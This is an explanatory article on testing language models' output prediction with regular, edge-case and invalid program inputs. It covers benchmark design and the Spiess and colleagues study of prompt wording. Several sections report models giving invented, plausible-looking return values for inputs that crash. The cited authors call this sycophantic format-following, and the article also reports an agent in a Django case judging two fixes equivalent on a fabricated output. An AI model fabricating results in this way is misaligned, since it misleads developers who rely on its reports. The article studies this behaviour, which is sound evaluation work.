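# Do language models recognise invalid program inputs? Testing them on regular, edge-case and invalid inputs

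## Output prediction and the three kinds of input

Output prediction is the task of stating what a program returns on a given input by reading its code, without running it. Programmers do this routinely, and researchers use the task to test large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Most of these tests contain only inputs that the program can handle. When the program cannot handle an input, the correct response is to report the error, but models sometimes give an ordinary-looking result instead.

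A very small program is enough to show the problem. The following function (a named piece of code that takes an input and returns a result) is in the programming language Python, and it returns the average of a list of numbers:

```python
def average(numbers):
    return sum(numbers) / len(numbers)
```

The second line adds up the numbers, counts them, and divides the total by the count. For the list [2, 4] it computes 6 / 2 and returns 3. (Python displays this as 3.0 but treats the two as equal.) For [5] it computes 5 / 1 and returns 5. The empty list, [], has a total of 0 and a count of 0. Python does not divide by zero, so it raises a ZeroDivisionError. This is an exception, an error that stops the program unless another part of the program handles it. Text such as "cat" fails earlier, when the function tries to add a letter to a number, and Python raises a TypeError.

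| Input | Kind | What the function does |
|---|---|---|
| [2, 4] | regular | returns 3 |
| [5] | edge case | returns 5 |
| [] | invalid | raises ZeroDivisionError |
| "cat" | invalid | raises TypeError |

The function's precondition, or input contract, separates the second row from the third. It is the condition an input must meet for the program to be required to work. Here, the input must be a non-empty list containing only numbers. A regular input is a typical input that meets the precondition. An edge-case input also meets it, but lies at or near the limit of what it allows. A list of one number is an edge case because it is the shortest list that has an average. An invalid input violates the precondition.

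An input's category depends on the program as well as on the input itself. For a function that sorts a list, [] is an edge case because the function returns an empty list without an error, but for the averaging function it is invalid. The averaging function's two lines of code don't state the precondition, so a reader has to work it out. Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, point out that developers often hold such assumptions without writing them down. In their example, the code declares a year field only as a whole number, although the developer expects it to be positive.

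In *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025) built a test from 427 programs in two existing collections, giving each program five regular inputs, five edge-case inputs and two invalid ones. One program reads a string of brackets and works out how deeply they nest. Its regular inputs are ordinary bracket strings. Its edge cases include a string of a hundred spaces and one with a hundred pairs of brackets inside an outer pair. For the invalid inputs, they called the function once with no string and once with an extra argument it does not accept.

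Abdollahi and colleagues found the correct answers by running a reference implementation, the program a tester executes to establish the right answer for each case. In output prediction, this is normally the same program that the model reads. They also used it to confirm that every invalid input raised an error, though some researchers don't require an error to call an input invalid.

### What a reasoning model does before it answers

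Many current models are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, sometimes at great length, before giving an answer. This text is called the reasoning trace. In output prediction, the trace tends to look like running the program by hand. The prompt in *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning* (2025) includes a worked example of this for a function that doubles a string and puts a letter on either side of it. The string starts as "hi", then becomes "hihi", and the function returns "bhihia".

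For the average of an empty list, the same procedure would record a total of 0, then a count of 0, and then reach a division by zero, where the error should be obvious. A model that answers immediately has to reach that division without writing anything down.

Reasoning steps make a large difference to accuracy, at least on inputs the program can handle. In *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026) gave models the same tasks with reasoning on and with it off or at a minimum. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got 74.8% of its answers right with high reasoning and 25.2% with minimal. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the figures were 63.8% and 8.6%.

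When a model traces a program, it can make a mistake at any step or in reporting the result, whereas an interpreter, the software that runs Python code, applies the language's rules mechanically. In one case that Abdollahi and colleagues examined, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash derived the correct string, "aaayyyaba", but then reported "aaayyyaab". A correct answer also does not prove that the model followed the program line by line. Chen and colleagues note that it may have recognised a familiar algorithm or found a formula that skips the intermediate steps.

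### Two opposite mistakes

A fabricated output is a return value that the model supplies for an input on which the program returns no value. For example, a model might answer that the averaging function returns 0 for [], when it returns no value. The answer is plausible because many averaging functions do return 0 for an empty list. A false alarm is a claim that an input is invalid or crashes the program when the input is valid and the program runs normally. A model would raise a false alarm if it answered that the function crashes on [5], perhaps because it assumed that one number is too few to average.

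Both differ from a miscalculation, such as giving 4 as the average of [2, 4], where the model correctly predicts that the function returns a number but gets the number wrong.

Papers use different names for these two mistakes. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026), which deals with invalid programs rather than invalid inputs, calls the corresponding mistakes "false success" and "false error". In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) write of a "plausible, fake, non-erroneous output", which is a fair description of the 0 above. In one of the false alarms that Abdollahi and colleagues collected, Gemini answered that a program would exceed its time limit, but the program was only slow and finished with the correct output.

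Fabricated outputs matter most to people looking for a fault. Spiess and colleagues observe that developers need to predict outputs when they diagnose failures, restructure code or add features. A developer tracing a failure is, almost by definition, asking about an input that broke something. A model that gives a normal return value for that input directs the search away from the cause.

The other main case is coding agents, in which a language model reads files, issues commands and edits code over many steps. An agent that can run code has little need to predict what it will do, but running it is not always practical, because a large project may need other software installed first and a protected environment costs money. Ugare and Chandra studied agents that had to judge code in a project without executing it. In one case, from Django, a widely used Python framework for building websites,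 the agent had to judge whether two proposed fixes would behave alike. Both were meant to print the last two digits of a year, including years before 1000.

One of the fixes called a function named `format`. Under ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the model assumed this was Python's built-in `format`, worked out that both fixes turn the year 476 into "76", and judged them equivalent. In that file, however, `format` is a Django function that expects a date and raises an AttributeError when given a whole number. The fix that calls it therefore crashes, and the model had fabricated its "76" output. The model's arithmetic was correct, but it had not checked which function the name referred to or what input that function requires.

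A test made up only of valid inputs would never catch a model inventing a return value where none exists, because the program returns a value for every valid input. The model's wrong answers on such a test would either give the wrong value or predict an error that doesn't occur.

A test with only valid inputs also cannot detect that a model never reports errors. If two models calculate perfectly, but one reports an error whenever the program would raise one and the other never does, both will score 100% on a hundred valid inputs. Adding the empty list to the test would distinguish them. A test with only crashing inputs (those on which the program raises an unhandled exception) has the opposite problem, because a model that always answered "error" would get full marks.

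A test needs both valid and invalid inputs, but a single overall score can still hide a model's failure to recognise the invalid ones. Abdollahi and colleagues chose ten valid inputs and two invalid ones per program, so a model that never flags anything as invalid would score 83%.

### CRUXEval and the common test format

The usual format for output prediction goes back to a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, that Gu, Rozière and colleagues introduced in *CRUXEval* (2024). It consists of 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines, each with one input. The question takes the form of an assertion, which is a line of Python stating that two things are equal. For the averaging function it would read `assert average([2, 4]) == ??`, and the model's job is to replace the question marks. Grading is then mechanical: the tester runs the completed line, and the answer is correct if Python accepts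 it. (A companion task runs the other way, giving the output and leaving the input blank.)

In the version of the prompt that Spiess and colleagues reproduce, the answer must be a literal, which is a value written out in full, such as 3 or "cat", rather than a calculation like 6 / 2 or a function call. Without some such rule, a model could fill the blank with `average([2, 4])`, and the assertion would hold although the model had predicted nothing. But an exception is not a value and has no literal, so the format leaves no natural place to report one. This substantially affects scores on inputs that crash the program.

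Later work has kept the rule. The prompt in *Debugging code world models* (2026) tells a model that predicts a program's execution line by line to give "only the final literal value". Oddly, the trace before the answer has a marker for exceptions.

The way Gu and colleagues chose their questions explains what the benchmark leaves out. They had Code Llama 34B, an open model from Meta, write about 102,000 functions and 489,000 input-output pairs, starting from the names of 69 standard Python operations on text, lists and dictionaries. They wanted problems that a good programmer could solve in a minute or so without notes, so they discarded functions that involved decimal arithmetic or ordinary division, which would have excluded the averaging function. They also discarded anything that took longer than two seconds to run or raised an uncaught exception.

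That last filter made sense because CRUXEval tests whether a model can follow code through to its result, and a crashing run has no result to compare with the model's answer. But the filter leaves CRUXEval with no crashing inputs, so its scores don't measure whether a model fabricates outputs for them.

Gu and colleagues argued that a good code model should understand and follow code as a strong programmer does, even though anyone who wants a program's output can run it. In 2024 the models were some way from that. GPT-4, the best of those tested, got 63% of the outputs right when it answered directly and 82% when it reasoned step by step first. It made some startling errors, such as consistently failing one question because it concluded that 6173 is less than 1000.

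Spiess and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both score about 99% on CRUXEval, so the benchmark can no longer separate the best models from one another.

One response has been to use longer program runs. Chen and colleagues assembled 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs, many of them solutions to programming contests, and paired a shorter run with a longer run of the same program. In one case, the shorter run goes through a loop five times and the longer run 1,002 times. Their strongest setting, GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning, predicted the final output in 93% of the shorter runs and 77% of the longer ones, so it evidently still makes errors in following long calculations. But every input in this benchmark is also valid, so the benchmark is no better than CRUXEval at detecting a model that never reports an error.

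Spiess and colleagues instead kept CRUXEval's short functions and altered the inputs automatically, for instance by changing a value while keeping its type. When an altered input made a function crash, they saved it in a separate set with the exception Python raised. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro answered nearly all the original questions correctly but did far worse on the crashing inputs under the original prompt.

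## Choosing invalid inputs and settling the right answer

A tester who adds an invalid input to an output-prediction test has to decide what the right answer is. It isn't always "the program reports an error", because some programs still run on inputs that violate their preconditions. Tests often don't separate whether an input violates the precondition from whether the program crashes on it.

The averaging function's precondition requires a list of numbers. A Python dictionary, which pairs keys with values, violates it, yet `average({2: "a", 4: "b"})` returns 3 because Python adds up and counts the keys. Returning a value for an input that violates the precondition is called silent acceptance. Conversely, if the programmer had mistakenly divided by `len(numbers) - 1`, the valid input `[5]` would cause a division by zero.

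| Input to `average` | Meets the precondition? | Crashes? | "What does the program do?" | "Is this input allowed?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [2, 4] | yes | no | returns 3 | yes |
| [5], with the mistaken `len(numbers) - 1` | yes | yes | raises ZeroDivisionError | yes |
| {2: "a", 4: "b"} | no | no | returns 3 | no |
| [] | no | yes | raises ZeroDivisionError | no |

The program's behaviour depends only on the code and the input, while the precondition alone determines which inputs are allowed. A model that answers "invalid input" for the dictionary is therefore right about whether the input is allowed but wrong about what the program does. That row has no right answer unless the prompt makes clear which question the model should answer. The problem doesn't show up with [2, 4] and [], since a model could get both right whichever question it answered.

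Ordinary code often accepts invalid inputs without raising an error. *ContractEval* (Lim, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a function that checks a list of numbers for duplicates. A typical version also accepts a string and returns a plausible answer, which the rest of the software then uses.

### A worked example with brackets

HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks that OpenAI released in 2021, includes the bracket program from the previous section, `parse_nested_parens`. It takes groups of brackets separated by spaces and returns the nesting depth of each group, so "(()()) ((()))" gives [2, 3]. With its variables renamed and its inner function unfolded, the reference solution works like this:

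```python
def parse_nested_parens(text):
    result = []
    for group in text.split(" "):
        if group:
            depth = deepest = 0
            for character in group:
                if character == "(":
                    depth += 1
                    deepest = max(depth, deepest)
                else:
                    depth -= 1
            result.append(deepest)
    return result
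```

A call with no argument raises a TypeError before any line of the function runs. A call with 123 enters the function but raises an AttributeError at `split`, because numbers don't have that method.

The text "abc" causes no error. The function treats every character except an opening bracket as a closing one, so the depth falls to -3, the deepest level stays at 0, and the function returns [0]. For a string of 100 opening brackets followed by one closing bracket, the depth rises to 100 and then falls to 99, so the function returns [100].

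Abdollahi and colleagues list that last string among their five edge cases for this program, so by their definition it is extreme but valid. Yet it leaves 99 brackets unclosed. Another of the five, as printed, has a group that starts with a closing bracket and contains three closing brackets for every opening one.

The function's docstring, the description at its top, doesn't make clear whether these inputs are valid. In Hugging Face's copy of HumanEval, it describes the input as groups of nested parentheses and never requires them to balance. But all its examples are balanced, and the docstring of a neighbouring task, which splits a string into bracket groups, does require balance. Requiring balance seems the more natural reading, because a bracket that never closes doesn't enclose anything. On that reading the published label is wrong, although [100] is still the correct prediction of what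 the program returns.

### Labelling by contract

One way to avoid such disputes is to write the precondition as code. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) did this for EvalPlus, a tool that adds tests to existing benchmarks. They used it to turn HumanEval into HumanEval+, raising the average number of tests per task from about 10 to 764.

EvalPlus makes most of its new inputs by slightly changing old ones, such as by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. Some changes produce invalid inputs. Two correct programs may behave differently on these, so a model's correct program could fail the test. Liu and colleagues therefore wrote contracts made of assertions such as `assert n > 0`. If an input makes the condition false, Python raises an AssertionError and EvalPlus throws the input away.

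A tester who wants invalid inputs can use the same contracts and keep the inputs that EvalPlus discards. Lim and colleagues reprint a contract for a function that computes the area of a cone's side. It requires the radius and height to be numbers above zero. If the radius is -3 and the height is 4, the function without its contract returns about -47.1, a negative area. With the contract, the same call raises an AssertionError. The tester therefore has to run exactly the code that the model reads.

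HumanEval+ has a contract for every task, including `parse_nested_parens`, so a tester can run the disputed string through the assertions. The result depends on what the contract checks. An assertion that the input is text would reject 123 but accept "abc". One that allows only brackets and spaces would reject "abc" but still accept the 100 opening brackets. To reject those, the contract has to compare the numbers of opening and closing brackets, and even then it would accept ")(", which has equal numbers of each in the wrong order.

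The main weakness of contracts is that an input can pass simply because nobody wrote the condition it breaks. Contracts can also be wrong in other ways. Lim and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini compare 542 of them with their task descriptions, and it judged 88% to be consistent. They add that even a consistent contract may not cover everything the developer intended.

### Labelling by crash

The alternative is to run the program and judge the input by whether it crashes, as Abdollahi and colleagues and Spiess and colleagues did. This takes little work, since nobody has to write a contract, and the tester can observe the right answer directly.

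But a rule that counts an input as invalid only when the program crashes misses every invalid input that the program accepts without an error. Abdollahi and colleagues could only have called the unbalanced string of 100 opening brackets valid or left it out of their test, because the program returns a value for it.

Lim and colleagues used nearly the opposite rule. They generated inputs that break chosen contract clauses, then ran each one on the reference implementation twice. The program had to finish normally with the assertions removed and fail at the intended assertion with them in place. Some tasks had no input that passed both checks, which reduced the set from 419 tasks to 364. If the reference code contains no assertions, no input can qualify as invalid under both this rule and the crash-based one, so the two kinds of test measure different abilities.

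They excluded ordinary crashes because a crash may have nothing to do with the condition under test. If a function requires positive numbers and receives Python's null value, None, it may raise a TypeError whether or not it checks that numbers are positive.

A crash also doesn't show whether the input is invalid or the program has a bug. HumanEval's `rescale_to_unit` takes a list of at least two numbers and rescales them so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. For [3.0, 3.0] it divides by zero. The list has two numbers, as the docstring requires, so this could be a bug. But the same number can't become both 0 and 1, so the docstring may have left out the condition that the numbers can't all be equal.

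In *Inferring Code Correctness from Specification*, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) face this problem when they generate inputs for code that may be faulty. They treat any input that causes an unhandled crash as invalid, but acknowledge that the code could be to blame and that it is hard to tell an invalid input from faulty code.

Reference solutions contain bugs too. Liu and colleagues found 18 defects in HumanEval's solutions, affecting 11% of the problems. One solution that checks dates rejects 31 December because its conditions are missing a pair of brackets. If the question is what the program returns for that date, the right answer is still `False`. The bug matters only when someone uses the program's output to decide whether the date is valid.

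### Checking whether correct solutions agree

Running several correct solutions to the same task can help separate bad inputs from bugs. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Performance Constraints for Evaluating and Improving Code Efficiency*, did this for programming-contest problems, which often have hundreds of solutions. They ran every generated input through all the solutions marked correct and discarded the input if more than 5% gave inconsistent results. Correct solutions should agree on any well-formed input but may disagree on a malformed one.

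In the bracket task, for example, another correct solution could delete every adjacent "()" from a group, repeat until none are left, and count the rounds. "(()())" becomes "()" after one round and disappears after two, so its depth is 2. This solution matches the reference on every balanced group. But for 100 opening brackets and one closing bracket, it deletes one pair and stops, returning [1] where the reference returns [100]. This disagreement supports calling the string invalid.

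For "abc", this solution has nothing to delete, so it returns [0], as the reference does. Agreement between solutions is therefore only weak evidence that an input is valid, and it is even weaker when the solutions use similar methods.

The check also fails when a task has several acceptable outputs. Yang and colleagues excluded such problems and required at least ten correct solutions for each problem they kept. HumanEval has one reference solution per task, so a tester would have to write more.

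With enough solutions, comparing their results can help identify the cause of a crash. If one solution crashes and the others all return the same value, that solution probably has a bug. If some crash and the rest return different values, the input is more likely the cause.

Yang and colleagues added a second filter, a validity checker that a language model wrote from the problem statement. They kept a checker only if it accepted the contest's official test inputs, which shows that it isn't too strict. But a checker that accepted everything would also pass, so it would make sense to test each one on inputs known to be invalid too.

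### Kinds of invalid input

Abdollahi and colleagues list the kinds of invalid input they wrote by hand. Most of them are easy to reproduce with the functions above:

| Kind | Example | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong type | `parse_nested_parens(123)` | raises AttributeError |
| Missing argument | `parse_nested_parens()` | raises TypeError |
| Extra argument | `parse_nested_parens("()", 5)` | raises TypeError |
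| Null value | `parse_nested_parens(None)` | raises AttributeError |
| Out-of-range value | cone with radius -3 and height 4 | returns about -47.1 |
| Malformed structure | `parse_nested_parens("(()")` | returns [2] |

A program can also output None, which is not an error. HumanEval's `longest` returns None for an empty list, as its docstring specifies. `find_closest_elements` requires at least two numbers but also returns None when given only one, which is silent acceptance of an invalid input.

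Invalid inputs also differ in how much of the program a reader has to follow before the fault appears. A missing argument is a shallow fault because it is visible in the call itself, while a deep fault appears only after several steps of execution. HumanEval's `parse_music` reads a string of notes and looks up the length of each in beats: "o" is 4, "o|" is 2 and ".|" is 1. For "o o| .| o o| x" it looks up five notes successfully, finds no entry for "x", and raises a KeyError, so it doesn't return even the five lengths it had already found. A model that skipped the last symbol would fabricate the output [4, 2, 1, 4, 2].

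Some faults fall in between. The first line of HumanEval's bracket function has a type hint saying that the input is a string, but Python doesn't enforce type hints. To predict the error for the integer 123, the reader has to notice the call to `split`.

A test needs invalid inputs with both shallow and deep faults. A model can detect a shallow fault, such as a missing argument, by comparing the call with the function's first line, so detecting one doesn't show that the model can follow the code. Both invalid inputs that Abdollahi and colleagues print for the bracket program have shallow faults.

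A test with only deep faults is also hard to interpret, because the model might miss the error after tracing a loop incorrectly, and it would have made the same mistake on a valid input of that length. Shallow faults show whether the model reports errors at all, and valid inputs of matching length show whether it can trace that far.

### Infinite loops and typed languages

Some invalid inputs make a program run forever, so it neither returns a value nor raises an exception. HumanEval's `find_zero` looks for a number at which a polynomial equals zero. It starts with the range from -1 to 1 and keeps doubling it until the polynomial has opposite signs at the two ends. The input [1] stands for the constant 1, whose sign never changes, so the loop never ends.

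The input [1, 0, 1] stands for 1 + x², which also never changes sign, but the right answer here is an error rather than another infinite loop. After 512 doublings, the square becomes too large for Python's `math.pow` function, which raises an OverflowError.

Testers usually stop a program after a time limit, but a timeout doesn't show whether the program was stuck in an endless loop or just slow. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026), a study of formal preconditions and other specifications for Java methods, treats a timeout like an exception when looking for invalid inputs. With a short limit, this could label a slow but valid input as invalid. It could also mark a false alarm as correct, as in the earlier case where Gemini predicted a timeout for a program that eventually finished. It is safer to include an endless loop only when the code shows that it can't stop, and to record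 "never finishes" as a separate answer.

Java checks types before a program runs, so a call with text in place of a number, or with an argument missing, normally never runs. This removes most of the shallow faults in the table and leaves mainly null values, out-of-range numbers and empty or malformed data. Misu and colleagues searched for inputs that made the reference implementation fail and found none for 55 of 120 methods in one collection and 146 of 662 in another. Testers therefore can't assume that every program in a statically typed language like Java has an input that crashes it.

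The programming language can also change what happens on the same input. Given an empty list, a Java version of the averaging function that uses decimal numbers would divide 0.0 by 0 and return NaN ("not a number"), silently accepting the input instead of crashing.

### Building a matched set of inputs

If the invalid inputs are shorter or simpler than the valid ones, a difference in scores may have nothing to do with validity. A tester can limit this by starting from one regular input and changing one thing at a time. For `parse_music`, the steps would be:

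1. Write down the precondition, using the docstring, the type marks and the example calls, and turn it into assertions. Here the input must be text made up of the three note symbols, separated by spaces. If the sources leave a condition open, either choose a reading and record it or avoid inputs that depend on it.
2. Pick a regular input and work out what makes it typical. "o o| .| o o| o" uses all three symbols and returns [4, 2, 1, 4, 2, 4].
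3. Push one property to its limit to get an edge case. The empty string returns [], and HumanEval's own tests include it, so it is clearly valid.
4. Break one condition in the regular input and leave the rest alone. Changing the final "o" to "x" gives a deep fault in a string of the same length. For a shallow fault, replace the whole string with None.
5. Look for a silently accepted input as well. `parse_music` has no obvious one, since any unknown symbol raises a KeyError, so this case has to come from another program, such as the bracket function.
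6. Run every input on exactly the code the model will read, with a time limit, and save the returned value or the type of exception. Keep the assertions from step 1 in a separate copy.
7. Run the inputs through the assertions and, if possible, through other correct solutions. Examine by hand any valid input that crashes and any supposedly valid input on which the solutions disagree.
8. Store two answers for each input, one for what the program does and one for whether the input is allowed. For the string ending in "x" these are "raises KeyError" and "no"; for "(()" in the bracket function, under the stricter reading, they are "returns [2]" and "no".

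## Wording the question so that the model can report an error

A tester has to write a prompt that allows "raises KeyError" as an answer, which the standard CRUXEval prompt does not. Spiess and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 named the correct exception for only 15% of crashing inputs under the standard prompt, but for 81% after they added an instruction and an example about exceptions.

### The crashing inputs

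Spiess and colleagues altered CRUXEval's inputs and separated those that crashed a function from the ordinary ones, which ran normally. They wanted ten new ordinary inputs per function and dropped functions with fewer, which left 684 functions with 7,524 ordinary inputs, including the originals.

The separate set contains 834 crashing inputs. The most common exception is TypeError, with 358 cases. Another 36 cases are timeouts, in which the function was still running after five seconds. The researchers confirmed by hand that the 11 programs involved loop forever.

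CRUXEval's functions have no written preconditions, so this study measures whether a model can predict a crash, not whether it can tell which inputs are allowed.

They gave the crashing inputs to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Nano, a smaller and older OpenAI model. They asked each question in a new session with no other instructions, and left the settings of each company's API (the interface through which programs use a model) at their defaults. These defaults affect the comparison between the three models.

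### The original prompt and the new one

The original prompt tells the model to complete an assertion with a literal value, "even if the function is incorrect or incomplete", and to add no extra information. Both of its worked examples run without error. One function returns the number 17 unchanged, and the other adds a letter to some text.

Consider how a model could answer the following question under those rules:

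```python
def f(n, p):
    return n[p]

assert f([1, 2, 3], 4) == ??
```

The function looks up position p in the list n. Python counts positions from 0, so the three items are at positions 0, 1 and 2, and looking up position 4 raises an IndexError. No literal can make this assertion true, because the program stops before it compares anything. A model can break the format and write that the code crashes, but to follow the instructions it has to invent a value.

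The new prompt uses the same function as its second example, with "IndexError: list index out of range" as the answer. It also tells the model to "complete the assertion with the exception type and message" if the code raises an exception. Since the error is written as text in quotation marks, it still counts as a literal.

Spiess and colleagues describe these as the only additions, but the prompt they print also no longer contains the words "even if the function is incorrect or incomplete". A model could easily read that phrase as an order to supply a value for code that fails. The printed version also includes a separate instruction about types, so it isn't clear whether the phrase was missing from every version they tested.

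Gu and colleagues wrote a second CRUXEval prompt for GPT models after finding that worked examples lowered those models' scores. It includes a warning that the code "may contain errors", but requires a completed assertion and nothing else. In their step-by-step prompt for GPT models, the task is to work out what the output should be "so that the assertion is correct", which assumes that such an output exists. Spiess and colleagues used the prompt with worked examples for all their models, so nobody has measured whether the "may contain errors" warning helps with crashing inputs.

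The GPT wording is still in use. *Playing Psychic* (2026), which studies how to predict when reasoning models will answer coding questions correctly, uses it for single functions and for chains of two or three, in which each function takes the previous one's output as its input. If the first function in a chain crashes, the next one receives no input, but the model must still complete the assertion.

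### What the new wording changed

The table gives the percentage of crashing inputs for which each model identified the exception Python raised (or, for an endless loop, that the program would never finish).

| Prompt | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.77 | 48.56 | 71.95 |
| With instruction to track types | 15.59 | 81.89 | 73.50 |
| With exception instruction and example | 80.58 | 98.20 | 88.49 |
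| With both additions | 81.30 | 98.92 | 89.93 |

The exception wording raised GPT-5.2's correct answers from about 123 to 672 out of 834. It also changed the models' ranking. Gemini was well behind GPT-5 Nano under the original prompt but almost perfect with the exception wording.

When GPT-5.2 did report an error under the original prompt, it always named the right one. With the exception wording, it reported some error for 88.61% of the crashing inputs, so for about 8% of them it correctly predicted that the program would fail but named the wrong error.

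Spiess and colleagues tried the type instruction because so many of the exceptions were TypeErrors. It tells the model to "STRICTLY ANALYZE both the TYPES and VALUES of every variable" and to consider how Python converts between types. The instruction helped Gemini a great deal but helped the two GPT models little. Even for TypeErrors, the exception wording worked better than the type instruction in all three models.

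### The cost on inputs that run normally

A model allowed to report errors might report them where there are none. To check for this, Spiess and colleagues reran the ordinary inputs with both additions to the prompt. They didn't test the exception wording alone on these inputs, so its separate effect on them is unknown.

| Model | Prompt | Original inputs (%) | Altered inputs (%) | All ordinary inputs (%) |
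|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | original | 99.12 | 79.61 | 81.38 |
| GPT-5.2 | both additions | 76.17 | 75.98 | 76.00 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | original | 99.10 | 99.36 | 99.34 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | both additions | 99.42 | 99.33 | 99.34 |
| GPT-5 Nano | original | 96.78 | 96.61 | 96.62 |
| GPT-5 Nano | both additions | 97.08 | 96.87 | 96.89 |

Gemini and GPT-5 Nano were no less accurate overall on valid inputs when they were allowed to report errors, so allowing this doesn't have to reduce accuracy. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from about 81% to 76%. In about 4% of the cases it had previously answered correctly, it now predicted an exception that didn't happen. Spiess and colleagues could not explain the rest of the drop.

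Much of the loss came from CRUXEval's original inputs, which make up only 9% of the ordinary inputs but account for nearly 40% of the net fall in correct answers. GPT-5.2's 99% score on them seems to have been fragile to other changes too. It fell to about 76% when the researchers kept the original prompt and inputs but either renamed the variables in the code or restructured the code without changing what it does.

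One possible reason is that GPT-5.2 had learned the published questions. CRUXEval came out in January 2024, and OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-5.2* gives the model's knowledge cutoff as August 2025. Spiess and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, the 23-point fall on the original inputs happened mostly because the question was no longer familiar, and the altered inputs, on which GPT-5.2 lost 3.6 points, give a better estimate of the new wording's effect.

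Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how often programs crash. With both additions, GPT-5.2 gained 66.5 points on crashing inputs and lost 3.6 on altered ordinary ones. If the two kinds of mistake count equally, the new prompt improves overall accuracy once more than about one input in twenty crashes. A developer looking for the cause of a failure probably sees crashes much more often than that, but someone predicting the results of routine calls to working code may see them less often.

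### Why did the wording matter so much?

GPT-5.2 seems able to detect most of the errors, despite its low score under the original prompt. With both additions, it reported an error for 91% of the crashing inputs but for only about 4% of the ordinary inputs it had previously got right. If it couldn't detect the errors, permission to report them should have changed nothing, or should have produced error reports on both kinds of input alike. It also usually named the right exception, which is hard to do by guessing. Answering "TypeError" every time would score 43%, about half of what GPT-5.2 achieved. Inability could still account for the 9% of crashing inputs on which it reported no error even with both additions.

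Spiess and colleagues suspect that the models follow the answer format too literally. They call this a form of sycophancy, the tendency of models to comply with the user at the expense of accuracy. If they are right, GPT-5.2 could work out that the code would crash but gave a value because the prompt required one. This explanation would fit OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-5.2*, which lists "stronger instruction adherence" among the model's differences from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

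But the improvement doesn't prove that GPT-5.2 had already detected the errors under the original prompt. The new instruction may have led it to check for errors it would otherwise have missed. Gemini's results suggest that something like this can happen. With the type instruction, which doesn't mention exceptions, Gemini went from identifying 49% of them to 82%. It may have detected type errors it had previously missed, but if that version of the prompt left out the phrase "even if the function is incorrect", the omission could also have contributed.

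The example is another possible cause. It could have shown the models how to write an error in this format, or suggested that errors are common. Half of the new prompt's examples crash, compared with about a tenth of the inputs in the study. A model that took the examples as typical would raise more false alarms, as GPT-5.2 did. Learning to answer "IndexError" can't explain the whole gain, because only 138 of the 834 crashing inputs raise one. Getting all of those right would have added at most 17 points to GPT-5.2's score, which rose by 66.

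The published results can't fully separate these explanations because several parts of the prompt changed together. A tester could change them one at a time:

| Change to the original prompt | What a large rise in detection would suggest |
|---|---|
| Remove only "even if the function is incorrect or incomplete" | That phrase was discouraging error reports |
| Add the exception instruction without the example | Permission is enough, and the model doesn't need to see a crash |
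| Add the crashing example without the instruction | The example is enough to show that errors are acceptable answers |
| Ask for the result in a free sentence, without mentioning errors | The demand for a literal was preventing error reports |
| Ask the model to check that each step can run, but still require a literal | The model was overlooking errors |

The tester could check whether the crashing example makes errors seem likely by adding a third example, `f([1, 2, 3], 2)`, which reads the last valid position and returns 3. If the model then reports fewer false errors and still detects as many real ones, the original two examples were probably making it too ready to report errors.

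Reasoning traces would be more direct evidence. For `f([1, 2, 3], 4)`, a model might write in its trace that position 4 doesn't exist and then answer `None`, which means it detected the error but followed the format anyway. If it treats the lookup as successful in the trace, it missed the error. This check only works if the tester can read the full trace, and OpenAI describes only "concise reasoning summaries" for GPT-5.2. In this study, GPT-5.2 may not have produced a trace at all.

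### Did GPT-5.2 reason before answering?

Spiess and colleagues were surprised that GPT-5 Nano did better than the larger, newer GPT-5.2. Nano led on exceptions and also, by 17 points, on the altered ordinary inputs. They guessed that Nano is a quantized version of GPT-5, one that stores its internal numbers less precisely to save memory and computation. Some earlier research suggests that quantization can make a model less sensitive to small changes in its input.

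OpenAI's documentation suggests a simpler explanation. GPT-5.2's default reasoning setting is "none", while GPT-5's is "medium". According to Microsoft's developer documentation for the *ReasoningEffort type*, all models before GPT-5.1 default to "medium" and don't support "none". That would include GPT-5 Nano, which came out in August 2025.

The study used default settings, so Nano was probably reasoning before it answered while GPT-5.2 was not. The prompt also forbade any extra information, so GPT-5.2 could not work through the code in its response. When reasoning is off, OpenAI instead recommends encouraging the model to outline its steps before answering.

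This seems to explain most of the gap on ordinary inputs better than quantization does. It requires no guess about how OpenAI built Nano, and Chen and colleagues found a gap of about 50 points between high and minimal reasoning in a single model. But it remains an inference, because Spiess and colleagues didn't repeat the test with GPT-5.2's reasoning turned on. The 99% on CRUXEval's original questions would also be surprising for a model that wasn't reasoning, unless it had learned the questions.

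GPT-5.2 ran with default settings under both prompts, so those settings can't explain why the new wording helped. If reasoning was off by default, the model identified 81% of the exceptions without it.

It doesn't explain Gemini's result either. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* lists "high" as the default for Gemini 3 Pro, so the model was presumably reasoning at length when it identified only 49% of the exceptions under the original prompt. Reasoning alone evidently doesn't make a model report an error when the prompt gives it no way to do so. Reasoning may help explain the uneven effect of the type instruction, since GPT-5.2 had no opportunity to analyse types before answering and Gemini did. But Nano probably had that opportunity too, and it improved by less than two points.

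Testing GPT-5.2 under both prompts, with reasoning set to "none" and then to "medium", would resolve much of this uncertainty. If the default reasoning setting caused the gap, GPT-5.2 at medium should come close to Nano on the altered ordinary inputs. If GPT-5.2 at medium still gave invented values for inputs that crash the program under the original prompt, the prompt's wording would be the more likely cause.

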